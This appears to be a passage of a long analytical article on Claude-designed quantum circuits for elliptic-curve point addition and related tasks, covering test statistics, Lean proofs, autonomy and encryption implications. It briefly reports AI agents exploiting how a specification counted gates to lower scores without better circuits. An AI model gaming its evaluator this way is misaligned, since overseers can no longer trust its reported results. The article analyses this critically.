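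The circuits' error rates also differ. Long and colleagues' adapted circuit gave the right result on 99.809 per cent of 100,000 random inputs, so it failed about 19 times in 10,000. The evaluator allowed Claude's circuit 2 failures in 10,000. Long and colleagues divide the competition circuit's score by its success rate to allow for repeated attempts, which barely changes the score, but a designer meeting the stricter limit might need extra gates or qubits. Some of the competition's savings also depend on the prime used by Bitcoin's curve being very close to a power of two, so they would not carry over to every other 256-bit prime.

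These differences are a reason to distrust small gaps between circuits. They are unlikely to explain a product three times lower, but finding out how much of that gap would remain would require rebuilding the circuits to a common specification. The same caution applies to the factor of 17, which compares two designs by different groups.

A late competition entry used 813 qubits. Claude's circuit uses 935, and Long and colleagues give 835 for the baseline, Luo and colleagues' circuit. The baseline therefore no longer had the fewest qubits when Anthropic published its post, unless the competition entry's different interface disqualifies it. The entry would also match or beat Claude's circuit on gate count if it needed no more than 4,006,673 Toffolis under the same rules, but very compact circuits tend to need many gates.

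Claude's circuit is still on the frontier. The competition's low-product entries all use more than 1,100 qubits, so a machine limited to 1,000 could not run them. But the comparison supports a narrower claim, that Claude found an efficient circuit in a range of qubit counts where the main earlier alternative was very slow. Designs with more qubits had already achieved much lower gate counts and products.

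### Seven tasks or eight

WWWhat's New also reported that Anthropic's post claims savings in both qubits and gates for all eight tasks, while the preprint claims them for seven.

Gu and colleagues do give the number as seven, and 林 and Antipov both repeated it. Anthropic is vaguer in the summary at the top of its post, where it introduces eight circuits and then says that Claude found designs better than the best published ones, without distinguishing the eighth.

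The elliptic-curve figures show why seven is the right number. Claude's circuit uses more qubits than Luo and colleagues' and more gates than Schrottenloher's, so it does not beat either circuit on both measures. The larger claim could be true against an older circuit that was worse on both, but that circuit would not be one of the best published.

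## How the circuits were checked and how much Claude did alone

These comparisons all assume that the circuits work. Gu and colleagues write that their evaluator "verifies" each design, but that word can mean that a program ran the circuit on a sample of inputs and found few errors, that a computer checked a mathematical proof, or that the circuit worked on a real quantum computer. Claude's point-addition circuit passed a test on sampled inputs, and a computer has checked proofs of some of the mathematics behind it, but nobody has run it on a quantum computer.

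### 100,000 inputs and 20 permitted failures

林 read the public test program for point addition. The program draws 100,000 inputs and accepts a circuit that fails on at most 20 of them, or 0.02 per cent. Errors in the phase or the scratch qubits also count, so a circuit can give the right coordinates every time and still fail.

Tests run on the simulator that Khattar and colleagues released can catch leftover scratch values. If a circuit resets a scratch qubit that still holds 1, the simulator flips the sign of that run at random, so the phase comes out wrong about half the time. A circuit that made this mistake on 1 per cent of inputs would fail about 500 of 100,000 runs.

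A pass does not establish that the true failure rate is 0.02 per cent or lower, because the number of failures in a sample depends partly on luck. If the true rate is $p$ and the program draws its inputs independently, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{j=0}^{20}\binom{100000}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{100000-j}.$$

| True failure rate | Average failures in 100,000 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
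| 0.01% | 10 | 99.8% |
| 0.02% | 20 | 56% |
| 0.025% | 25 | 19% |
| 0.03% | 30 | 3.5% |

A circuit with a true failure rate of about 0.029 per cent would have a 5 per cent chance of passing. That rate is the 95 per cent upper bound for a circuit that failed exactly 20 times, and a pass alone supports no tighter bound. For a circuit with no failures, the upper bound would be about 0.003 per cent. 林 notes that the "OK" in the public results file was produced by the team's own tool under the task's rules.

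A 95 per cent bound is also less reassuring when a search makes many attempts. Suppose Claude submitted 20 different circuits, each with a true failure rate of 0.03 per cent, and the evaluator drew new inputs each time. The chance that at least one would pass is about even. Reusing the same inputs would remove this element of luck, but Claude could then end up with a circuit that works better on those inputs than on others.

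Khattar and colleagues designed their verifier to deal with both problems. It generates the inputs from a cryptographic hash of the circuit file combined with a secret value, so any change to the circuit produces new inputs that the designer cannot predict. They also require the probability of a false pass to be below $2^{-128}$, small enough to make repeated attempts useless. By that standard, a circuit that passes 102,400 tests without a failure has a certified failure rate below 0.1 per cent. With 20 failures in 100,000 tests, the certified limit would be about 0.15 per cent, five times the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence.

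The evaluator may contain mistakes, and a search for lower scores will tend to find any that help. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026) describes a separate project with agents built on Claude models. As part of their method, the researchers validated the evaluator for each challenge before any agent submitted a solution, then left it unchanged. Outsiders can at least look for mistakes in Gu and colleagues' evaluator, because its code is public.

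### What the Lean proof covers

Random tests are bad at ruling out rare exceptions. A 256-bit input has about $10^{77}$ possible values, so 100,000 samples cover almost none of them. Antipov reports that Claude found a general formula for recovering past choices, tested it numerically, and then formalised the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This was a sensible precaution because Claude's first rules had worked only on small examples.

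According to 林, the public Lean documentation covers the mathematics of recovering branches and a worst-case limit of 590 rounds. It also says the proof does not cover the complete quantum circuit or its resource count.

Claude's Python program turns the formula into a circuit of about four million Toffoli gates plus many simpler ones. If the program put one gate in the wrong place, the circuit could be wrong even though the theorem would still be true. Only the sampled test checks for that kind of mistake.

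The 590-round limit is also for a longer calculation than the one in the circuit, which stops after 533 rounds. How often 533 rounds are enough depends on the distribution of inputs, and the evidence for it comes from sampling. 林 explains that inputs needing more rounds can be among the 20 permitted failures.

It is therefore misleading to say that Claude "proved its circuit in Lean". *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) does describe quantum programs with Lean proofs of both correctness and resource use.

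The lack of a hardware run is a smaller gap in the evidence than it may seem. On a noisy machine, engineers would struggle to separate a design mistake from a hardware error. A simulator also lets them inspect the phase and every scratch qubit directly, which a single measurement at the end of a run does not. Engineers would learn from a hardware run whether a machine could keep 935 logical qubits working for long enough, and how many physical qubits and how much time that would take.

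### The decoder for DQI

Antipov's other main example, the Reed–Solomon decoder, relies on permitted failures even more directly. It performs a large piece of uncomputation within the optimisation algorithm DQI.

DQI prepares a superposition of error patterns and computes a shorter string, called a syndrome, from each. It then has to clear the error pattern and keep the syndrome. To do this, a decoder works out the pattern from the syndrome and subtracts it from the register that holds the original. If the decoder is right, that register returns to 0.

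In a Reed–Solomon code, each error adds a sequence to the syndrome in which every term is a fixed multiple of the one before. The multiplier identifies the error's position. For example, suppose that the arithmetic is modulo 7 and two errors have multipliers 2 and 3:

- The first error contributes 1, 2, 4, 1.
- The second contributes 1, 3, 2, 6.
- The syndrome is their sum, 2, 5, 6, 0.

The decoder receives only the last line and has to recover the multipliers. It can do this by finding the shortest rule that generates the syndrome. Here, each term is five times the previous term plus the term before that:

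$$s_n = 5s_{n-1}+s_{n-2} \pmod 7.$$

The multipliers are the solutions of $x^2=5x+1$ modulo 7, which are 2 and 3.

The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm finds the rule by reading one term per step, so four terms always take four steps. At each step, it uses its current rule to predict the next term and, if the prediction is wrong, corrects the rule using an earlier one. The extended Euclidean algorithm, which the earlier circuit used, reaches the same answer by repeatedly dividing polynomials, but the number and length of the divisions depend on the syndrome.

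The new circuit reserves 19 qubits for an exceptional intermediate value, and about one run in 10,000 needs more. At that rate, the 403 million simulations that Antipov describes would include about 40,000 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 1 per cent of its value. This is much more precise than the limit on a point-addition circuit's failure rate that comes from passing its test. The precision helps only if Claude simulated the error patterns that DQI produces, because DQI weights patterns by their number of errors, and that number may affect how often a decoder needs extra space.

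### When a circuit may fail

Claude did not introduce the idea of allowing rare failures. Khattar and colleagues list several ways that designers save Toffoli gates by accepting such failures, such as dropping some carry bits in an addition, shortening intermediate registers and limiting the number of rounds. Gu and colleagues also write that a designer can sometimes leave out the parts of a circuit that handle rare inputs and still keep the probability of failure under control.

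Doing this makes the most sense when users can detect a failure and try again. In DQI, they can measure the register that the decoder was supposed to clear and discard the run if the result is not 0. *Cycle Codes and Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2026) shows that this keeps exactly the cases in which the decoder succeeded. Losing one run in 10,000 matters very little compared with saving hundreds of qubits. But the check misses faults that clear this register and leave the wrong phase or a dirty scratch qubit, so the evaluator still has to test for both.

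An attack on elliptic-curve cryptography has a similar safeguard. It ends with a candidate for the secret key, which an ordinary computer can quickly check against the public key. If the candidate is wrong, the attacker runs the algorithm again.

The number of repetitions inside a single run still matters. Suppose the algorithm performs $n$ point additions in a row, each with a failure rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on the inputs it receives. The whole sequence then fails on at most a fraction $n\varepsilon$ of inputs, and Khattar and colleagues' bound on the distance from the correct quantum state becomes

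$$2\sqrt{n\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.02 per cent, the bound is about 0.03 for one addition and 0.28 for 100. At 1,250 additions it reaches 1, the largest possible distance, and no longer guarantees anything. The real effect on the answer would probably be smaller, but guaranteeing a long computation would require a lower failure rate.

Random sampling can also miss inputs that an algorithm uses unusually often. The slope formula for adding two points divides by $x_2-x_1$, so it fails when the points have the same $x$-coordinate. Two random points on a 256-bit curve almost never do, so a test with 100,000 random inputs would not find the problem. But if an algorithm started from a badly chosen point, this case might occur in every run.

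A permitted failure rate is much harder to justify when nobody can check the final result. In a chemistry simulation, for example, failures might slightly shift an estimate of a molecule's energy. Researchers could repeat the calculation many times and get the same wrong value, so they would need a separate argument that the error was too small to matter.

Failure rates can also distort comparisons between designs. If a new circuit is allowed to fail and an older one never does, some of the saving comes from the looser requirement, and the older design might also have been smaller under the same rule. Khattar and colleagues partly address this in their competition by adding the expected overhead of repeated runs to a circuit's score where they allow failures. In the point-addition test that 林 describes, a circuit can pass with up to 20 failures, so a search that minimises only gates and qubits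 does not favour a circuit with no failures over one with 20.

### What "largely on its own" means

Anthropic's phrase "working largely on its own" is a fair description of the design work, but people made several of the decisions around it.

| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the eight tasks | The researchers |
| Writing the specifications and setting the permitted failure rates | The researchers |
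| Supplying the evaluator | The researchers |
| Proposing, writing and revising circuits | Claude |
| Deciding whether a circuit passed and scoring it | The evaluator |
| Asking for a wider search | The researchers, occasionally |
| Finding the recovery formula and writing its proof | Claude, with Lean checking the proof |

If autonomy means the share of decisions between the specification and the finished circuit that Claude made without a person, Claude had a great deal of it. It could choose the algorithm, decide what to store and rewrite the whole circuit after an error, and nobody intervened in the ordinary cycles. It did not choose the problem or decide what would count as success.

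The evaluator also gave Claude a list of errors and a score after every attempt, information that human designers often have to work hard to get. This made working alone for 53 hours much easier than it would be on a problem where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

The 53 hours apply only to the elliptic-curve task. The search covered several approaches in parallel, so the figure is the length of the run, not the total work the model did. Claude also started with a published classical method and could draw on what it had learned from earlier research, so comparing 53 hours with the years people spent on the subject is misleading.

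The effect of the occasional requests for a wider search is harder to judge. Such a request contains no mathematics, but it might still change the outcome if Claude would otherwise have kept refining a conventional design. Neither 林 nor Antipov reports how many requests there were or whether one came shortly before Claude decided to reconstruct past choices. Running the same search several times without the requests would directly measure their effect.

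*Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design* (2026), a later paper on circuits for pricing financial contracts, describes in more detail how the work was divided. In some runs, Claude's instructions were to start by proposing up to four distinct designs and, before writing any circuit, to describe the values each would keep, its arithmetic, its uncomputation and its expected resource use. Asking for alternatives at the start may reduce the need for someone to step in later. Helper programs did numerical work, while Claude chose and revised their code. A separate process then recounted the resources and checked the submitted circuit.

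### How the outlets described Claude's role

林 gave the most useful account of the human role. In the same sentence as the 53 hours, 林 noted that people wrote the initial instructions and sometimes asked Claude to explore more widely. A summary near the top of the article mentions the permitted failures.

Antipov reported the same kinds of intervention but described the run as having minimal human involvement. That description is reasonable for the 53 hours, but it does not cover choosing the task or writing the tests. Křelina described the models as working independently and did not mention human involvement or permitted failures.

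Antipov ends his article with a stronger claim, that a language model can independently check the solutions it finds. Claude tested its formula and wrote a formal proof, which goes beyond proposing a circuit and waiting for a score. But Lean checked the proof, and Antipov explains earlier in the article that a separate program checked the circuits.

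## How other quantum computing researchers responded

The news articles quoted no outside specialists, but at least five papers by other researchers cited the preprint in October and November 2026. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) lists it alongside work on language models that calibrate quantum processors and discover error-correcting codes. The other four come from groups that had also used AI to design parts of quantum programs.

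None of the four papers sets out to reproduce Claude's circuits, which would mean repeating the search or retesting the published circuits. One group reused the method, so its own results depend on it. That is a greater commitment than a citation, which shows only that researchers knew of a result. Another group says it has better circuits, which would have to perform the same task under the same rules with lower counts, but it has not released them.

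| Paper | Group | AI used | How the researchers check circuits | Relation to the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khattar and colleagues | Google Quantum AI | AI coding agents | Classical simulation of sampled inputs, or of all inputs where there are few enough | Parallel work on many of the same problems |
| *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* | Phasecraft and Virginia Tech | Agents built on Claude models | Exact checks | Parallel work on different problems |
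| *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design* | Singapore Management University | Claude | Tests, plus a proof for one circuit | Reuses the method |
| Kohli and colleagues | Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI | Gemini 4 Carbon | Proofs in Lean | Cites it as earlier work |

### Three groups with the same idea

Two of these papers are dated 22 and 23 October, about a week after the preprint, but both groups had started work well before it came out. Marcos Crichigno and Steve Flammia, who wrote *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, accepted their last AI-designed solution on 9 October. Khattar and colleagues write that they worked independently and in parallel, and mention a talk on the same benchmark problems, recorded two weeks earlier.

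All three groups drew on earlier work. In March 2026, researchers at Google and elsewhere published an estimate of what it would take to break elliptic-curve cryptography. They withheld their circuits but released the simulator and test program, and the organisers of the ECDSA.Fail competition built it on that software. According to Khattar and colleagues, the preprint also builds on the March paper's circuit model. By 17 November, Kohli and colleagues had described it as "already known" that AI agents can produce compact arithmetic circuits with feedback from such tests, citing the preprint and Khattar and colleagues' paper as evidence.

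Specialists therefore had less reason than the press to be surprised by AI-designed circuits. The new parts for them were the particular circuits and the range of tasks. The parallel results make it less likely that the savings in the preprint come from a quirk of one team's evaluator, but they do not confirm any particular circuit.

### Testing the evaluator first

Crichigno and Flammia summarise the preprint accurately, including the figure of seven tasks out of eight. They agree with its premise that researchers can trust AI-designed circuits if an ordinary computer can check them. They contribute a fixed procedure for building and validating the checking program.

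An agent first writes the checking program in discussion with a researcher. Before any other agent proposes a solution, the program has to handle a case with a known answer, reject deliberately broken solutions and, where possible, reproduce published results. Once the researcher approves the program, the system freezes it and records its cryptographic fingerprint. Any later change to the program invalidates all earlier scores.

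This procedure caught a serious mistake in one of their three projects. The task was to build circuits from CNOT gates, which flip one bit if another is 1, and rotation gates, which change the phase. Each circuit had to apply certain phases and leave the bits in a specified final arrangement, but the first draft of the checking program compared only the phases. A circuit could have computed temporary values, applied the phases and passed without undoing the computation, using half the resources a correct circuit needs. One of the deliberately broken circuits exposed the mistake.

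In another project, an attempt to reproduce a published table revealed that the program had left out some terms from the formula for a physical system's energy. The corrected program showed that the published table was not optimal. For a grid of nine sites, the table's ordering had a score of 237 (lower is better), while an exhaustive search of all 362,880 orderings found one with a score of 201.

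Outsiders could test Gu and colleagues' public evaluator in a similar way by giving it circuits with known faults.

Crichigno and Flammia also insist on exact checks, since agents can exploit tests that only sample the inputs. They point to the ECDSA.Fail competition, where some approximate circuits passed because their designers had tuned them to the test inputs. This is a fair warning about the preprint's point-addition test, which also samples. But a rule against sampling would limit what researchers could attempt. In the CNOT project, the largest circuits had eight qubits, so the program could check all 256 inputs. Nobody can check every pair of points on a 256-bit curve, so an exact check there would require a proof covering the whole circuit.

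The agents' 19 accepted solutions brought large savings, although the size of each depends heavily on the baseline:

- For representing 225 interacting particle sites on qubits, the agents cut the cost measure by 37 per cent relative to a standard method and by 23 per cent relative to a leading optimiser.
- For moving data around an 8 × 8 grid of qubits, they needed 73 per cent fewer swaps than a standard network. That network ignores which qubits have to interact, and a simple rule had already beaten it on every case tested.
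- For the CNOT circuits, they reduced one eight-qubit example from 73 gates to 25. The baseline made no attempt to share work between parts of the circuit.

The 23 per cent figure is the most informative because it comes from a comparison with another optimisation method. None of these tasks shows whether the agents perform better or worse than the search in the preprint.

### Google's competition and its unreleased circuits

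Khattar and colleagues responded most directly. They say in their acknowledgments that the preprint appeared while they were finishing their own manuscript, that the two studies overlap significantly, and that the preprint's results are "strong". They were also preparing a public competition on the website Kaggle, with three benchmark problems and $150,000 in prizes.

One benchmark is the inverse square root, $1/\sqrt{x}$, which a simulation needs to calculate the force between charged particles. The reference circuit makes a rough estimate $y$ and improves it with one step of Newton's method:

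$$y_{\text{new}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,y\,(3-xy^2).$$

If $x=4$ and the first estimate is 0.45, the step gives about 0.493, much closer to the correct 0.5. The video game Quake III used the same method. The reference circuit uses 260 qubits and 7,735 Toffoli gates. There are only about 3.1 million possible inputs, so the competition's program tests all of them rather than a sample. It tests each one 64 times and allows no failures.

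The other two benchmarks are a Reed–Solomon decoder for the optimisation algorithm DQI and a set of table lookups for simulating FeMoco, the metal cluster in an enzyme that turns nitrogen into ammonia. In the FeMoco task, participants may also change how they represent the molecule mathematically. The organisers set minimum values for two properties of that representation so that nobody can win with a distorted version of the molecule that is easy to simulate.

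The preprint covers many of the same problems as the competition, which raised the question of whether Claude had already won. Khattar and colleagues say it had not, and they consider the competition still open because their internal results improve all three benchmarks "beyond the circuits reported to date". They presumably include Claude's circuits in that comparison, since they write this just after discussing the preprint.

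The Google team has not published the improved circuits or their gate counts, but it printed a SHA-256 hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file but cannot use to reconstruct it. When Google releases the circuits after the competition, readers will be able to confirm that the team already had those files in October. Until then, they cannot tell from the hashes how many gates the circuits use or whether they work. The March paper gave readers more evidence because it included a zero-knowledge proof. Readers have to take the group's word for the new claim for now, though it is plausible because the group has worked on these problems for years.

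A fair comparison will also have to use decoders that perform exactly the same task. In the Reed–Solomon benchmark, earlier steps of the algorithm have already measured and reset the register that held the error pattern, so the decoder only has to remove the minus signs left by those measurements. A decoder that has to clear the error pattern from a register has a different task, and its gate count may differ for that reason alone.

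### The method applied to finance

Monit Sharma and Hoong Chuin Lau, in *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design*, state that their design process follows the preprint's, which makes theirs the clearest case of reuse. They designed circuits that calculate the payoffs of two financial contracts, one of which depends on three assets over 20 dates. That contract pays out early if all three assets have risen by at least 10 per cent on one of five dates. Otherwise, the holder may lose money if any asset has fallen more than 30 per cent at some point.

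The circuit has to follow the three prices along every possible path. In the model, each random movement takes one of 32 equally spaced values, numbered 0 to 31. An obvious design converts each movement into a change in the logarithm of a price, rounds it and adds it to a running total. Claude's design uses the equal spacing to avoid this. Let $K_{t,k}$ be the sum of the numbers drawn for random factor $k$ up to date $t$. The logarithm of asset $i$'s price relative to its starting price is then

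$$C_i(t)=t\,d_i+\sum_{k=0}^{2} b_{ik}K_{t,k},$$

where $d_i$ and $b_{ik}$ are fixed numbers. The circuit needs to store only the three sums, none of which can exceed 20 × 31 = 620, so each fits in ten qubits. When the contract requires a decision, the circuit works out what it needs about the prices from these sums, then clears the temporary values. Claude's modular inversion circuit also saves qubits by storing less and reconstructing the rest.

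The new circuit reduced the Toffoli–qubit product by a factor of 2.39, and the circuit for the other contract reduced it by a factor of 4.84. Both comparisons are with reference circuits from the same project that perform the same task with the same precision and counting rules. Sharma and Lau note that published estimates for such contracts differ in the operations they count and the limits they set on accuracy. Using internal references avoids the mismatches that complicate the comparison of elliptic-curve circuits. But a weak reference would inflate the gain, so the factors measure the savings over one sensible alternative, not over the best known circuit.

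Some of the saving also depends on the contract's exact parameters. When Sharma and Lau changed the assets' volatility and correlation, a direct adaptation of the first design lost its advantage. A new search found a circuit better than the adapted reference by a factor of 1.35. All the figures cover only the payoff arithmetic, not other parts of the pricing algorithm, such as preparing the random paths.

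They prove that the first contract's circuit performs its specified integer calculation correctly for every input, including the phases and the scratch qubits. That calculation only approximates the contract. In a separate analysis, they put the probability of an error above the permitted size at about 6 in 100 million, well below the limit of 1 in 100,000. This is much stronger evidence than a sampled test provides.

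The researchers supplied the tasks and controls, and Claude proposed and wrote the designs with help from conventional programs. Sharma and Lau caution that some ingredients of the designs may not have come from Claude, and they do not claim that this kind of search works better than others. Their paper shows that a group outside Anthropic could get useful circuits from the method, but it does not show how much the search itself contributed.

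### Proofs instead of tests

The approach's main limit is that a search relying on fast classical tests can never consider circuits that a classical computer cannot simulate. Kohli and colleagues address this by having their agents write Lean proofs instead. Five of the six researchers on Khattar and colleagues' paper also worked on Kohli and colleagues' paper, so the two Google papers are not independent opinions.

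A researcher first writes a specification in Lean that describes the permitted starting states and the required final states, with gaps for the program, the resources it uses and the proofs. Teams of agents fill the gaps. A separate checker verifies each submission and confirms that the agents have not altered the specification. The teams share verified results on a wiki and discuss unproven ideas in online conferences every four hours. Ideas exchanged between teams accounted for an average of 39 per cent of the reduction in resource use across three scientific applications.

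The largest gain was for an arithmetic circuit that calculates the arcsine of a 25-bit number. The score is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which also require many resources on error-corrected machines. Kohli and colleagues count a Toffoli as four T gates.

| Stage | Qubits | T gates | Product | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit published in 2018 | 245 | 440,576 | About 108 million | – |
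| Search with fast classical tests | 102 | 4,884 | 498,168 | 217-fold |
| Search with Lean, still classically testable | 100 | 4,152 | 415,200 | 260-fold |
| Search with Lean, no restriction on gates | 100 | 3,698 | 369,800 | 292-fold |

Most of the improvement came from the same kind of search that Gu and colleagues used. Proofs in Lean then allowed designs that the classical simulator cannot simulate. For example, the earlier circuit needs $4r$ T gates to calculate one bit from $r$ products. The new one puts a qubit into a superposition of 0 and 1, records the products in its phase and makes the two branches interfere. This takes $2r+2$ T gates, or 12 instead of 20 when $r$ is 5.

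The 290-fold headline figure relies on an eight-year-old baseline, a familiar weakness. Kohli and colleagues say in a footnote that the newer inverse-square-root circuit from Khattar and colleagues could make the baseline up to three times more efficient, which would bring the gain nearer to 100-fold. However, the old circuit is also less accurate than the new one, which favours the old circuit in the comparison.

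The agents also reduced the cost of three complete simulations, where proof matters more because fast classical tests do not apply to the whole circuit:

- The cost fell 11.8-fold for the rate at which fusion fuel absorbs energy from a fast helium nucleus.
- It fell 8.22-fold for the motion of electrons and nuclei in a light-sensitive molecule.
- It fell 2.49-fold for the energy levels of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down medicines.

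In the fusion case, the main idea came from physics. The simulation repeats a block of gates many times, and the number of repetitions depends on the strongest interactions the circuit must allow for. The earlier circuit allowed for impossible arrangements, such as many electrons at one point. The new one uses the rule that at most two electrons can share a point, which cuts the number of repetitions 12.8-fold. Each repetition needs 1.42 times as many T gates, so the total number of T gates falls about ninefold. The rest of the gain comes from reducing the number of qubits from 5,650 to 4,338.

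The smallest of the three gains, 2.49-fold for the enzyme, has the most careful baseline. The lowest published resource estimate was 2.26 trillion, but the researchers first applied recently published improvements to that design, which reduced it to 1.09 trillion. They could have reported a gain of about 5-fold if they had used the published figure.

Lean can confirm that a program meets its specification, but people still have to check whether the specification describes what they want. Some agents exploited how the specification counted Toffoli gates and lowered their scores without improving the circuit, so the researchers had to revise the specification.

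Kohli and colleagues take none of the baselines for their five problems from the preprint, so their gains do not show that their agents beat Claude. Besides citing it on classical testing, they cite the preprint when explaining why they score circuits by a product. They write that such a score discourages designs that repeat a great deal of computation "to save a handful of qubits", but do not say which of Claude's circuits they mean. If they mean the point addition circuit, the remark is rather harsh, because that circuit uses hundreds fewer qubits than Schrottenloher's and came from a search that minimised a very similar product.

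## What the work means for encryption

SecurityLab's headline about a 17-fold cut in the cost of breaking cryptography is wrong for reasons beyond the remaining hardware problems, which Antipov acknowledged. Claude's circuit performs one operation in an attack on one family of cryptography, and researchers had known since March of a design for the whole attack that needs fewer gates.

### Statements that nothing was broken

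Readers can infer from what Antipov and 林 write that the researchers broke no encryption, but neither says so explicitly. 林 does not mention cryptography, and notes only that the count of 935 qubits leaves out much of what a physical, error-corrected machine would need. Gu and colleagues classify the task as "number theory" in their abstract, which does not mention cryptography either.

Explicit reassurances came later and concerned other research. On 30 November, Anthropic released several papers on lattice cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It said the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). In CyberScoop's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) also reported that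 the company saw no real-world risk to present-day security. Soon afterwards, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies said that cryptographic findings disclosed by AI companies posed no immediate, widespread threat, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Quantum* page, which summarised reporting by The Record.

These statements are about different work and are not verdicts on the October circuits. The better evidence is that no machine could run the circuits in an attack. Anthropic wrote in October that existing quantum computers have too few qubits for many of the algorithms that promise practical advantages.

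### Four results that get confused

A report of "broken encryption" may refer to any of four quite different results.

| Result | What someone has produced | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper subroutine | A circuit that performs one part of an attack with fewer gates or qubits | Claude's point-addition circuit |
| Estimate for a whole attack | A calculation of the machine and time that all the parts together would need | Google's estimate for Bitcoin's curve |
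| New mathematical attack | A method that needs fewer steps than a cipher's designers had allowed for | Anthropic's attack on the signature scheme HAWK |
| Attack actually run | A key recovered on real equipment | A toy-sized elliptic-curve key |

A cipher can remain safe in practice after a new mathematical attack. An attack that reduces the work from $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{120}$ is 256 times faster, but nobody can carry out $2^{120}$ steps. A more efficient subroutine lowers the estimate for a whole attack only if that subroutine accounts for a large share of the work and no equally good one was available before.

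The attacks people have run on quantum computers are still very small. Alvy (2026), in *Avances en el descifrado con hardware público de claves de criptografía*, a post on the Spanish blog Microsiervos, describes a prize-winning attack that used publicly available quantum hardware against an elliptic-curve key. Alvy compares it to opening a toy lock and says that breaking serious encryption would take far more qubits.

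### Where point addition sits in Shor's algorithm

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a secret number $k$. The public key is the point $Q = kG$, the sum of $k$ copies of a fixed point $G$, which the owner can compute quickly using shortcuts. An attacker has to find $k$ from $Q$, which is called the discrete logarithm problem.

Shor's algorithm starts with a superposition of all pairs of numbers $(a,b)$ and computes, for every pair at once,

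$$aG + bQ = (a+kb)\,G.$$

Many pairs lead to the same point. For example, suppose the curve has only seven points and $k$ is 3. The pairs that lead to $5G$ are (5,0), (2,1), (6,2), (3,3), (0,4), (4,5) and (1,6). Whenever $b$ goes up by 1, $a$ goes down by 3, wrapping round at 7, so the amount by which $a$ goes down is the private key.

Measuring the pair at this stage would give a random pair and no information about the step. The algorithm therefore first applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel for every outcome $(c,d)$ except those with $d = kc$ modulo 7. If the measurement gives (2,6), an ordinary computer divides 6 by 2 to get 3 and checks it against the public key. The amplitudes cancel this way only if the circuit has already cleared its scratch qubits.

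Most of the work is in computing $aG + bQ$. On a 256-bit curve, $a$ and $b$ have 256 bits each, so handling one bit at a time would take 512 point additions. Designers reduce that number with windowed arithmetic. The circuit reads $w$ bits at a time, looks up the matching multiple of $G$ or $Q$ in a table of $2^w$ precomputed points, and adds it to a running total. With 16-bit windows, it needs 32 additions, 16 each for $a$ and $b$.

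*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) lists what one of these additions has to store. The running total and the looked-up point have two coordinates each, and the slope of the line between them is a fifth number. With 256 bits for each number and 16 for the window, that makes 1,296 qubits, so compact designs have to reuse some of this space. Each addition also includes the resource-intensive modular inversion.

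Shor's algorithm also breaks RSA, the other widely used form of public-key cryptography, but the RSA version relies on multiplications built from modular additions, so a better inversion circuit does little to improve it. Shor's algorithm does not threaten AES, the cipher that protects most stored and transmitted data. SecurityLab's headline phrase "breaking cryptography" is therefore much too broad, even as a description of what the circuit might one day be used for.

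### Google's estimate for the whole attack

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, March 2026), from Google and other institutions, estimates the quantum computing resources needed to find one private key on the curve secp256k1. One version of the attack uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The lowest gate count published before that was about 200 million. The earlier design with the fewest logical qubits used 1,100, but it needed more than 100 billion gates.

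Babbush and colleagues estimate that the physical machine would need fewer than 500,000 qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than an earlier estimate of about 9 million. They assume superconducting qubits on a flat chip, each connected to four neighbours, with one error per thousand operations. They also assume that the control system takes 10 microseconds to react to a measurement, and they add 5 microseconds for overhead. At the resulting 15 microseconds per Toffoli, the two versions would take about 23 and 18 minutes.

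An attacker could shorten the wait by completing half of the algorithm in advance, because that half involves only $G$, which is the same for every user. Once a public key appeared, the machine would need about 9 or 12 minutes more. Bitcoin records a new block of transactions every 10 minutes on average, so a machine that fast could sometimes steal a payment before it was recorded. Babbush and colleagues call this an "on-spend" attack. An "at-rest" attack targets a key that has been public for a long time, and can take days.

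The evidence is stronger for the logical counts than for the physical qubit estimates. The group's zero-knowledge proof shows that a point-addition circuit of the stated size works on 9,000 random inputs. This supports the logical counts because the resources needed for the whole attack follow from those needed for one addition. The proof does not cover the conversion to physical qubits, which depends on the assumed chip and error correction.

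Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits because they consider it prudent to stop publishing the details of improved quantum attacks. They acknowledge that specialists disagree, and mention that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued for both secrecy and full openness. Gu and colleagues made the code for their point-addition circuit public. The extra risk looks small, because Schrottenloher and the ECDSA.Fail competitors had already published circuits with fewer gates, and nobody can run any of these circuits.

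### The same attack with Claude's circuit

Combining 林's counts with Babbush and colleagues' hardware assumptions can give a rough estimate of how Google's attack would perform with Claude's circuit. None of the researchers made this calculation.

The number of additions has to be an assumption. With 16-bit windows it is 32, which fits Google's totals reasonably well. Long and colleagues give 2.993 billion as the Toffoli–qubit product of a Google point-addition circuit. Dividing that by 1,450 or 1,200 qubits gives between 2.1 and 2.5 million Toffolis per addition, so Google's totals would pay for 34 to 36 additions, or for 32 with something left over for table lookups. (Babbush and colleagues also mention 208 additions when they discuss sharing an attack among several machines. That number cannot lie behind their totals, because 90 million Toffolis would leave only about 430,000 for each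 addition, less than half of the lowest published count.)

The rest is multiplication:

- Gates: 32 additions at 4,006,673 Toffolis each come to about 128 million. The lookups would add a few million.
- Logical qubits: 935 for the addition and 16 for the window make 951.
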